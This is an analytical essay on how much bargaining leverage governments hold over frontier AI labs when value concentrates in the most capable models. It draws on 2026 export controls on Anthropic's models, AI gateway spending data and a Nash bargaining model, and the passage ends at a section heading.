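# State leverage over AI labs if economic value concentrates in the most capable models

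## The question and the powers each side holds

State leverage over AI labs is the power of governments to win concessions from the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The US Commerce Department used that power on 12 June 2026 in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It told Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, that it needed a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 was then the strongest model on public sale. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans. The shutdown was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

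The capability frontier is the level that the few most capable models have reached at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds models at or very near that level. A government has leverage over a frontier lab, or the lab over the government, when refusing a request would harm the side that refuses more than the side that asks. Leverage therefore depends heavily on each side's outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if talks fail.

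If only the most capable AI systems add economic value beyond what cheap, widely available models already provide, do governments gain or lose bargaining power over the companies that build them? The June letter shows why the answer is not obvious. Anthropic's older models stayed online. If those models, or a rival's free one, had served customers equally well, the order would have cost the company little, and threatening to repeat it would give the government little leverage. If customers needed Fable 5 in particular, the order removed the product the company's income depended on, but it also harmed the government's own economy by depriving American firms of something they could not replace.

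### What a frontier lab sells and what it needs

A frontier lab spends heavily to train a model and then sells access to it over the internet. Customers send questions or tasks and get back answers, but they never receive the model's weights, the numerical parameters they would need to run the model without the lab. Labs charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a little shorter than a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer's permission, so neither the developer nor a government can easily switch them off later.

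Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares. According to Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay for what they use. It spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing to research and develop future models. It has also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that sum however little its customers use. Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

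A company with fixed bills and customers who can easily leave is exposed to anyone who can interrupt its sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it, which is nearly two years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. With that reserve, Anthropic would survive a ban of a few weeks, but it might not survive a ban of a few years while still paying its cloud bills.

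Besides customers and capital, a lab needs chips, electricity and a small pool of researchers. Very few firms supply some stages of chip production. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

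| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the circuits | 10,000 | 1 |

Labs are thus among the less concentrated parts of their own supply chain. Akimitsu adds that when few suppliers make an upstream input, the main risk to a buyer is losing access to it, because the input is such a small share of the final cost that even a steep price rise would add little to the total.

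Few companies reach the frontier, mostly because of the cost. A lab has to pay for training before it earns anything from the model, and it needs chips, data centres and specialists that a few large firms already have. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. According to the same brief, the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, where the investment is also concentrated.

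As of December 2026, American companies make all of the most capable models. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Google's Gemini 4 Neon third on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The order of the leaders depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first on a set of professional tasks. A top ranking does not mean a model can match a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its own staff.

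### Gap, labs, states

When people say that value concentrates at the frontier, they may mean that the best models are much more capable than the next tier, that only a few labs are at the top, or that only a few states contain those labs. These conditions don't always occur together, and each affects a different relationship.

How much a user loses when the best model becomes unavailable depends on its lead over the alternatives. The gap in test scores has been modest. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, within three points of Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. On its revised index in September, the two leaders scored 53 and the third-strongest open-weight model scored 42, so the best open-weight model trailed by at most eleven points. Index points are a poor guide to economic value, though, since a few may separate a model that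 finishes a week-long task from one that fails halfway. The gap can also shrink without the leading developer's consent through distillation, in which another developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

The number of labs matters a great deal when one of them refuses a customer such as the Pentagon, which then needs another supplier of equal quality. The evidence points towards competition. The OECD counts eight labs on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, up from two labs three years earlier, and finds that a lab usually stays there for only a few months. However, this count overstates how many labs are at the top of the market, because the frontier includes the best model at every price, even low ones.

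An antitrust index counts firms, but a government such as Brazil's or Japan's also has reason to count the states whose laws govern the leading labs. If all eight labs at the frontier answer to the same American export-control office, they are not eight independent suppliers to a foreign buyer, because that office could stop them all. They still compete for customers within the United States. Roughly speaking, the late-2026 market has several labs at or near the top and a moderate gap below them, and almost all of it is under American or Chinese jurisdiction. This concentration of jurisdiction most affects middle powers, which are states like Japan or Germany that have real economic or industrial weight but no frontier lab of their own.

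### Total value and marginal value

The total value of AI is a poor guide to anyone's bargaining power. Suppose an insurer spends $200 of staff time on a difficult claim. A free open-weight model saves $150 of that, and the best model on the market saves $160. AI is then worth $160 a claim to the insurer, but the best model saves only $10 more than the free one. That $10 is the best model's marginal value. It is the most its maker could charge per claim, and all the insurer would lose if a government took the model away.

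The frontier premium is the difference in value between the best model and the best cheap or free alternative. It is also the source of a lab's rent, meaning earnings above what a supplier needs to stay in business. If the free model improves until it saves the insurer $158, the insurer still gets nearly all the benefits of AI, but the premium falls to $2. That removes most of the value that a lab could withhold or a state could threaten to block.

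Older AI capabilities have been getting cheaper. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. In the summer of 2026, the programmer Simon Willison pointed to a DeepSeek model that cost about three cents a task, while the models that beat it on the same chart cost between 40 cents and three dollars. Capability this cheap can be very useful to an economy without giving anyone leverage, because a buyer who loses one source can find another. However, AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots, so the OECD warns that a user's bill may rise even as the price per token falls.

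The premium also varies greatly between users. Mowshowitz judges that Fable 5.2 is worth its price on hard, complex or long tasks, but that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company. Kan and colleagues likewise observe that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. They built their test around fields where they think the strongest models matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law, and deliberately left out government administration. On that reading, losing access to the strongest models would barely affect a tax office but would matter to a signals-intelligence agency, so a state's dependence on them may vary from one ministry to the next.

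### What states can do

A lab's home state, meaning the state whose law governs it, has the most levers over the lab. For most frontier labs, that is the United States.

- Purchasing: it can buy from a lab or stop buying, as President Trump did in February 2026 when he told federal agencies to drop Anthropic's technology.
- Export licences: it can forbid a lab to serve foreigners without permission, and it can do so by a confidential letter to one company.
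- Compulsory orders: under the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, the Biden administration in 2023 required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.
- Ownership: it can take a stake in a lab, as the Trump administration has already done with the chipmaker Intel, or take over the whole company.
- Permits: it can speed up or hold back the approvals that data centres and power plants need.

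These levers differ in legal strength. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that American rules do not clearly treat a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export. A government that buys a stake may also get less control than it expects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust will choose most of the board, so simply buying stock would give a government very little say.

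Nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership or control to the state, is the strongest form of state leverage. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* contends that Washington is more likely to proceed in stages, from mandatory reporting to conditions on release and then to government priority over a lab's capacity, with a formal takeover only after a crisis or if the earlier steps fail. Growing state control through contracts, licences, orders or stakes, without full ownership, is usually called soft nationalization, and the article argues that it has already begun.

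A host state is one where a foreign company builds fixed assets such as data centres or oil wells. Before construction, the state can offer or refuse land, electricity and tax relief. Afterwards, it can raise taxes, tighten rules or, at the extreme, seize the site. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the obsolescing bargain. The company loses bargaining power once its investment is fixed in a country, because it can no longer threaten to build elsewhere. A data centre only partly fits this pattern, because the weights of the model it runs can be deleted in moments and its chips age quickly.

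A buyer state hosts neither the lab nor the data centres. It can close its market or set conditions for entry, which gives it more leverage the larger its market is. It can fund sovereign AI, a programme to secure AI capacity that foreign states cannot switch off, or use open-weight models for the same purpose. It can also ask for an access guarantee, a commitment by a lab or its home state to keep supplying the best models. The OECD expects countries without a strong AI industry to gain productivity from imported models but capture little of the rent, and to remain exposed to price rises, export controls and selective access. A state may also close its market in retaliation. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), the risks Anthropic lists for investors include Washington restricting its dealings with China and Beijing responding by limiting access to American models.

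### What labs can do

- Withholding: a lab can refuse particular uses, as Anthropic refused mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, or decline to release a model at all.
- Moving: it can threaten to put its next data centre, its research staff or its headquarters under another government.
- Keeping its best model for itself: it can use the model to speed up its own research, or to compete with its customers, and sell the public something weaker.
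- Loss of staff: it can warn that researchers will resign if the state takes control, which would leave the government with an ageing model and nobody to build the next one.

Labs already withhold models from general sale as an ordinary commercial practice. From April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Fable 5, to a strictly limited circle of users, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in October, only selected users could try it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This practice also weakens labs politically. The Cairo Review article observes that a lab that calls its own model too dangerous for general sale has conceded the main premise behind state control.

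Threatening to move looks like the weakest of the four against Washington. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, and its largest computing suppliers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, are also American. The threat is stronger against a host state that is still competing for a data centre.

Keeping the best model in-house becomes more attractive for a lab as models take over research. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A lab that gains more from using its model than from selling it has less to fear from a ban on sales. But it still needs outside money and computing power, which are harder to get without customers.

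The threat of resignations protects a lab only if the state wants future models as well as the current one. The Cairo Review article applies this point to China, where the government could seize a lab far more easily than Washington could, but the best researchers might leave and the work might slow.

Cloud companies can also shift power between a lab and its government, because they own the machines that run the lab's models. Press reports cited in the same article suggest that Amazon's cloud division, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, alerted American officials to the weakness in Fable 5 that preceded the June letter.

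## Does the money go to the best models? Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The claim that only the most capable models add economic value can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading is that cheap models have already given the economy whatever they can, so any further gain has to come from the capability frontier. The loose reading is that buyers pay a premium for frontier models and very little for others. Spending data can test the loose reading directly but the strict one only indirectly, because they show what customers paid for a model, which may be far less than they gained from it.

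### Why buyers might pay more for the best model

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row, and its chance of success at each step doesn't depend on the others. At 99% per step, it finishes the task about 60% of the time (0.99^50). At 95% per step, it finishes about 8% of the time. On a five-step task, the success rates would be 95% and 77%. A buyer with short tasks could accept the weaker agent, but a buyer with long ones would find it almost useless.

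This arithmetic assumes that nobody catches a mistake until the end. Suppose a person checks the work after every ten steps and makes the agent redo any block it got wrong. The 99% agent then needs about 5.5 attempts on average to get through the five blocks, and the 95% agent needs about 8.4. The gap shrinks from a factor of eight to a factor of 1.5, and if the weaker agent costs a tenth as much to run, it may well be the better buy. The premium for reliability therefore depends heavily on how long the work takes to check. Adding up a column of figures again takes seconds, but checking a legal opinion or a large change to a program can take a specialist most of a day.

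Some work depends on being better than an opponent. If two opposing law firms use the same free model, neither gains an edge, and either would pay a lot for a better one. The same goes for traders, and for hackers and the people who defend against them. The premium for a better model doesn't shrink as models improve, because it depends on the size of the lead. Much of the value cancels out across the economy, since one side's gain is the other's loss, but it still matters to governments that compete in intelligence and defence. Most paid work doesn't involve this kind of contest. For example, a clinic that sends its patients clearer letters loses nothing when another clinic does the same.

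Competition can also remove the profit from older capabilities. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can host it, and the hosts undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found more than 20 companies hosting some of the same open-weight models. It also found that the price of 2023's state-of-the-art capability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. The average price paid per token barely moved, because buyers kept switching to better models.

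This kind of competition concentrates revenue but not value. An insurer that saves $150 a claim by using a free model still saves that money, but the saving barely appears in a chart of AI spending.

### What buyers spend

Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many labs, and publishes monthly figures on that traffic. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens in June 2026 and took just under 4% of the spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives 36% and 8.6% for July, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives 56% and 14% for August. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens, then comparing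 the results, gives the relative price of a closed token, meaning one from a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed token compared with an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 7.8 times |

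The token share has since risen again, and heise online (2026) reported on 19 October that it had passed 70% for the first time. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August.

Spending on closed models rose by about 30% in July even though their share of spending fell, because total spending on the gateway rose by 37%. Anthropic received 65% of the money for 30% of the tokens, and its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. In coding agents, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Back-office agents, which handle internal company work, accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending in June.

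Buyers apparently pay for capability among open-weight models too, since most of the growth in spending on them went to the stronger ones. Vercel attributes more than 90% of July's increase to two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's share of spending barely changed, although its volume kept growing.

Very little of this money depends on having the best model. Fable 5 was the strongest model on sale in July, and it received 13.2% of gateway spending, less than Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model from the same company. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% between June and July because most of its new traffic went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. The premium goes to a group of expensive models near the top, and a government that removed only the best one would leave most of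 the group in place.

### How far to trust the figures

Vercel is reporting its own traffic, and it sells a service that makes it easy to use many models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that sensible companies mix expensive and cheap ones. It values every request at the lab's list price, which ignores discounts. Its open-weight share counts only four Chinese labs that serve their own models, so it leaves out open-weight models such as Google's Gemma. The gateway data also excludes chatbot subscriptions and direct contracts with labs, which probably favour closed models, as well as open-weight models that companies run on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

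Labs' own revenue is a useful check on the gateway data because it covers sales through every channel. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collects the figures Anthropic gave with its funding rounds. Annualised revenue was above $5 billion in August 2025 and above $47 billion in May 2026, roughly a ninefold rise in nine months. Cheap alternatives were plentiful throughout. So even if the gateway data is biased, customers were not abandoning expensive models for free ones.

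The largest published study of usage comes from OpenRouter, another service that passes requests on to many labs. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The staff saw the time, model and token count of each request but not its text, and they sorted a sample of about 0.25% of requests by subject. Open-weight models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025, a share the study called an equilibrium. On Vercel's gateway, their share was under 10% in December 2025 and above half by August. Either the balance shifted abruptly or the two services have very different customers, and probably both are true. A share from one platform is therefore not a reliable measure of the whole market.

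Demirer and colleagues studied which uses need the best models by combining public OpenRouter data with firm-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and scoring each model on its benchmark results. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who used models for role-play or translation chose much weaker ones. When tokens were ranked by the ability of the model that produced them, even the token at the 90th percentile came from a model well below the best available. They concluded that for many uses the extra capability doesn't appear to justify the extra price. They also found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet never accounted for more than 30% of tokens. Customers must have had reasons for choosing closed models that the scores don't measure, such as reliability, speed, legal assurances or habit.

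Two estimates of how strongly buyers react to price differ partly because they make different comparisons. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models on OpenRouter and found that a price 10% lower went with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Better models usually cost more, so quality hides part of the effect of price in that comparison. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily price changes among companies hosting the same model, where quality hardly varies. They estimated a price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut brings slightly more than 10% extra tokens. Neither estimate shows how much a customer would lose if the top models disappeared and only the open ones remained, which is what a government would most want to know.

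### The case that the premium will not last

The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued in spring 2026, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, that the labs are making the wrong bet. They accept that AI creates enormous value but expect most of it to go to chipmakers and to companies that use models well, rather than to the labs.

The essay first argues that customers can easily switch models. Facebook keeps its users because their friends are there, and Booking.com and Uber have similar advantages, but language models do not. A customer can change supplier by editing a setting, and keeps the data that would adapt a model to its business. If the leading labs raised prices together, buyers could switch to a weaker model, so open-weight models cap what the labs can charge. The essay compares MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude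 Opus 4.6 at $25. Patience (2026) makes the same point about closed labs' margins in *Patience on AI*, arguing that open models can set the price without winning market share.

Labs also can't pause spending to collect profits without losing their lead, so they put their earnings into the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. They cite EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, as a precedent. By 1980 EMI needed rescuing because it had spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead.

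On this account, the rents go first to the suppliers of scarce inputs. AI chips made up 9% of the output of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in 2025, and are projected to make up 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with TSMC that a newcomer can't quickly match.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's strongest argument against value concentrating in the most capable models is that most work is not held back by a lack of intelligence. A tax authority could use the best model to search old files for signs of fraud, but older models can already do much of the searching, and every decision against a taxpayer still needs a legal justification and may go to appeal. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 to put hospital records on computers, but hospitals did not reorganise around the technology, and more than a decade later physicians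 spend about half their day completing the records. By the same logic, moving from a six-month-old model to the newest one adds little compared with redesigning the work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo therefore advise middle powers to adopt AI well and to fund a shared open model slightly behind the frontier as insurance.

They allow for exceptions. Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. Labs might gain from a similar loop in coding, and a model that improves itself would be the extreme case.

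Some of this fits the later data well. In July, three-quarters of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models there have a half-life of six weeks. But easy switching undermines the usual explanation for high prices, that customers are trapped. If Vercel customers can leave Anthropic by changing one line of code and most of the money still stays, they presumably think its models are better at what they need. The price cap also looks loose, since Opus 4.6 sold for nearly 22 times as much as the model that was supposed to limit its price.

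Azure customers switched between models less than the essay implies. Demirer and colleagues found that in any given month, more than half of firms used only one model, and most of the others devoted more than 90% of their usage to one.

### How long a lead lasts

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly cheap models catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones in September 2026. It used results from METR, a research group that rates an AI agent by the longest task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, but their task length had been doubling every 5.5 months, compared with every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates held, which would be surprising, open models would catch up in about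 eleven months. Mozilla found that either kind was good enough for jobs under eight hours.

Mozilla advocates open-source software, and others read the evidence differently. In a comment on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, one of the people behind an earlier proposal for a publicly funded European AI laboratory argues that Chinese open models are falling further behind. The commenter cites a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, and contends that Chinese developers' own scores are inflated and that the gap grows under independent testing. CAISI also has a stake in the answer because it belongs to a government competing with China. Its evaluation predates GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the Z.ai and Moonshot models behind most of July's growth in open-weight spending.

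Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed, and that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness in real work. Some of the disagreement may come from the tests, since models with similar scores can differ greatly on long tasks.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is one reason leads are short. A lab that trains a frontier model pays for failed experiments as well as the final run, while a follower can buy the finished model's answers at list price and train on those. At $40 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens of Fable 5.2's output would cost $4 million. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in half a year on computing for future models. This comparison overstates the follower's advantage, because the follower still needs a capable base model, chips and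 skilled staff, and can learn only from what the lab sells. Even so, each sale to a rival helps shorten the lead that made the sale valuable. A lab can slow this by screening customers or withholding its best model, but it then gives up revenue it needs for the next one.

The cap on prices depends on someone continuing to publish strong weights. Most of the leading open models come from Chinese labs, and Beijing could tell them to stop. Meta is another source. According to Patience, it released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open, three days later.

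A four-month lead can still be worth a great deal on some tasks. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

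Suppose a finished project is worth $500 to a client, a failed one is worth nothing, and checking each attempt costs $100. Ignoring token prices, an attempt by the model with a 41.3% success rate is worth about $107 on average ($206.50 minus $100 for checking), while an attempt by a cheaper model with a 21% success rate is worth $5. Doubling the success rate multiplies the value about twentyfold because the cheaper model's work barely covers the cost of checking it. If checking were free, the better model's attempts would be worth only about twice as much.

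This is good evidence of a large premium on whole projects handed to an agent with no human help. It is weaker evidence of a premium when a company breaks the same project into pieces and has its staff review each one, which is the kind of reorganisation Garicano and Saa-Requejo have in mind. The best score also rose more than sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026, so today's second-best models already do far more than anything on sale a year earlier.

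### What investors are betting on

Investors have priced the labs as if the premium will last. Peterson asked how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify the valuations at which they raised money in 2026, $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. Peterson worked backwards from these valuations, assuming a profit margin and a discount rate (the annual return investors demand for waiting and for risk), and solved for the revenue.

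With a 15% discount rate and a cash margin that rises to 25% of revenue, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion in annual revenue by year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, the total falls to $733 billion. The two companies were taking in at least $71 billion a year when they raised the money, so their combined revenue would need to grow about tenfold under the easier assumptions and almost fortyfold under the stricter ones.

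In the stricter case, OpenAI's revenue of $1.32 trillion at a 25% margin yields $330 billion of cash a year. If that grows by 2% a year forever, an investor who demands a 15% return would pay about $2.6 trillion for it in year ten ($330 billion times 1.02, divided by the 13-point gap between the two rates). Discounting that over ten years at 15% divides it by about four, leaving $640 billion today. Three quarters of OpenAI's valuation therefore depends on profits from after the tenth year, although the best model in this industry loses its place within months.

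Small changes in the assumptions greatly affect the combined requirement. Counting only half of the value from after year ten raises it to about $4.6 trillion. By October, investors were discussing higher valuations of about $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. At those valuations, the two companies would need $5.37 trillion in the stricter case and $1.41 trillion in the generous one.

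The valuations show how much the labs depend on the premium, but they aren't evidence that it will survive, and Peterson doesn't argue that investors are right. Selling access may not be enough, so Peterson also considers other income, such as royalties on drugs that a model helped to discover, payments for finished results and stakes in companies that use the models. OpenAI already owns part of one such company, Thrive Holdings. A lab that earned its money this way could profit from its best model without selling access to it, and its income would depend much less on the price of open-weight tokens.

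### Weighing the two views

The evidence to December 2026 supports the loose reading for a limited set of uses and counts against the strict one. Buyers pay heavily for top-tier models in coding, back-office agents and long projects that are costly to check. Outside those uses, most tokens already run on models well below the frontier, and people keep buying more of them, which suggests those models add value. Spending figures probably overstate how concentrated value is, because competition lets buyers get the value of cheaper models for almost nothing.

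Garicano and Saa-Requejo seem right that the newest model changes little in much of the economy, and their tax office is a good example. They seem too confident that the labs' prices will fall. Their argument implies that easy switching should have reduced Anthropic's price premium by now, but on Vercel's gateway the premium widened in July, even as open-weight models gained share. One reason may be that total spending is growing so quickly that buyers have not yet had to choose between expensive and cheap models. Patience reports that Anthropic's growth had slowed by October, and the premium would face a much harder test if AI budgets stopped rising.

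A clearer test would track customers when an open model matches the closed model they use. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right, many should switch to the open model within a few months and keep the savings. If value concentrates at the frontier, they should move up to the newest closed model and spend as much as before. In July, 81% of the gateway's tokens ran on models that had not been there six months earlier. Customers therefore switch quickly, but some switched for more capability and others for a lower price, and the 81% figure does not separate the two.

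The suspension of Fable 5 in June was close to a natural experiment. When the model came back on 1 July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Most of the original users had therefore found something else or had only been trying it out. That suggests they could manage without it, but it had been on sale for only four days before the suspension, and the other Claude models stayed available throughout. A team that had built its work around Fable 5 for a year might have responded very differently.

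Experiments inside firms would give better evidence. A researcher could give similar teams models of different ages, let only some teams redesign their work, and measure what they produce instead of what they spend. If the redesign mattered far more than the model, even on long tasks, the frontier premium would mostly reflect timing and habit. If teams with older models fell behind however well they reorganised, losing access to frontier models would be a serious economic threat.

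## What should follow: a bargaining model with four scenarios

The frontier premium matters to governments because it determines what each side would lose if talks broke down. Economists' standard rule for how two sides divide the gain from a deal can convert the size of the premium into prices and concessions.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who would both gain from a deal but want different terms. It sets a few conditions for a reasonable outcome: the two should leave no gain unclaimed, sides in identical positions should gain equally, and removing options they would have rejected anyway should not change the result. Only one rule meets these conditions: choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. If the sides can pay each other in money and have 10 to divide, they should split it equally, because 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4.

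Each side therefore gets its outside option, meaning what it would have without a deal, plus half of the gain from agreeing. If V is the total value of a deal and a and b are the two sides' outside options, the first side gets a + ½(V − a − b).

### One set of numbers

Suppose the best model is worth $100,000 a year to a company, and serving the company costs the lab nothing. If a free model is worth $90,000 a year to the same company, the premium is $10,000 and a single seller can charge $5,000. If the free model is worth only $20,000, the premium is $80,000 and the seller can charge $40,000.

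A second lab with an equally good model lowers the price but leaves the premium unchanged. The labs undercut each other until the price is close to cost, so the company keeps almost the whole 100. It would still fall back to 20 if it lost access to both labs' models.

Now suppose the company is abroad and both labs answer to the same home state, which can forbid them to export.

| | Free model worth 90 | Free model worth 20 |
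|---|---|---|
| Frontier premium | 10 | 80 |
| Price with one seller | 5 | 40 |
| Price with two equal sellers | near 0 | near 0 |
| Foreign buyer's loss if the home state blocks both sellers | 10 | 80 |
| Concession the state wins if it splits that loss equally with the buyer | 5 | 40 |

The concession could be non-monetary, such as a vote at the United Nations or a ban on a rival's telecoms equipment. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) limits such demands to the loss the target would suffer by refusing, which here is 80. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant state's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. An export-control office that can stop several competing labs at once has that ability.

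Competition between the labs even makes it cheaper for the state to carry out its threat. Blocking the sale costs the home country 40 in export income if there is one seller charging 40, but almost nothing if there are two sellers charging almost nothing. A government that wants influence abroad therefore doesn't need to protect a national champion, as long as all the leading labs are under its law.

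When the premium is only 10, governments barely need the labs. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a government holding the weights of an open model controls the capability on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. Grogan also claims that open models have caught up with the frontier, but the results from late 2026 contradict this. The argument still holds for any task an open model can do well enough.

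### Harsher threats are harder to believe

The state's position towards its own labs is more awkward, because shutting down a model hurts the country more than the lab. Suppose a lab has one customer at home and one abroad, and each pays 40, half the premium of 80. If the government shuts the model down, the lab loses 80 in sales and the home customer loses its gain of 40, so the country loses 120. With a premium of 10, the lab would lose 10 and the country 15. Whatever the premium, the country loses 1.5 times as much as the lab.

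A government will carry out the threat only if the benefit, such as removing a security risk or warning other labs, is worth more to it than the damage. If the benefit is worth 50, the government would go ahead at any premium up to about 33, where the country's loss reaches 50, and the lab would concede up to 33 to avoid the ban. State leverage over the lab therefore rises with the premium up to that point and then collapses, because the lab has more to lose but knows that the government won't act.

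*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo 2000) illustrates the logic with a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with $1 million in stolen money. The policeman gets nothing if he reports the theft, so he settles for half the money. A longer prison sentence for the thief doesn't raise the bribe.

Real bargaining is less abrupt, because a lab doesn't know whether its government values a shutdown at 50 or at 500. Muthoo notes that one side can use a costly delay, such as a strike, to show the other something it would not believe if merely told. A government could use a short ban in the same way. A government that deals with many firms can also accept a loss with one to keep the others in line, which Clayton and colleagues suggest is how a dominant state makes its threats believable.

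The government can also make the cheaper threat of banning only foreign sales. The ban would cost the country the lab's 40 in export income but would not affect the home customer, so a government that gains 50 would carry out the threat. This ban requires the lab to tell foreigners from citizens, which Anthropic could not do quickly in June 2026.

### Several rival labs in one state

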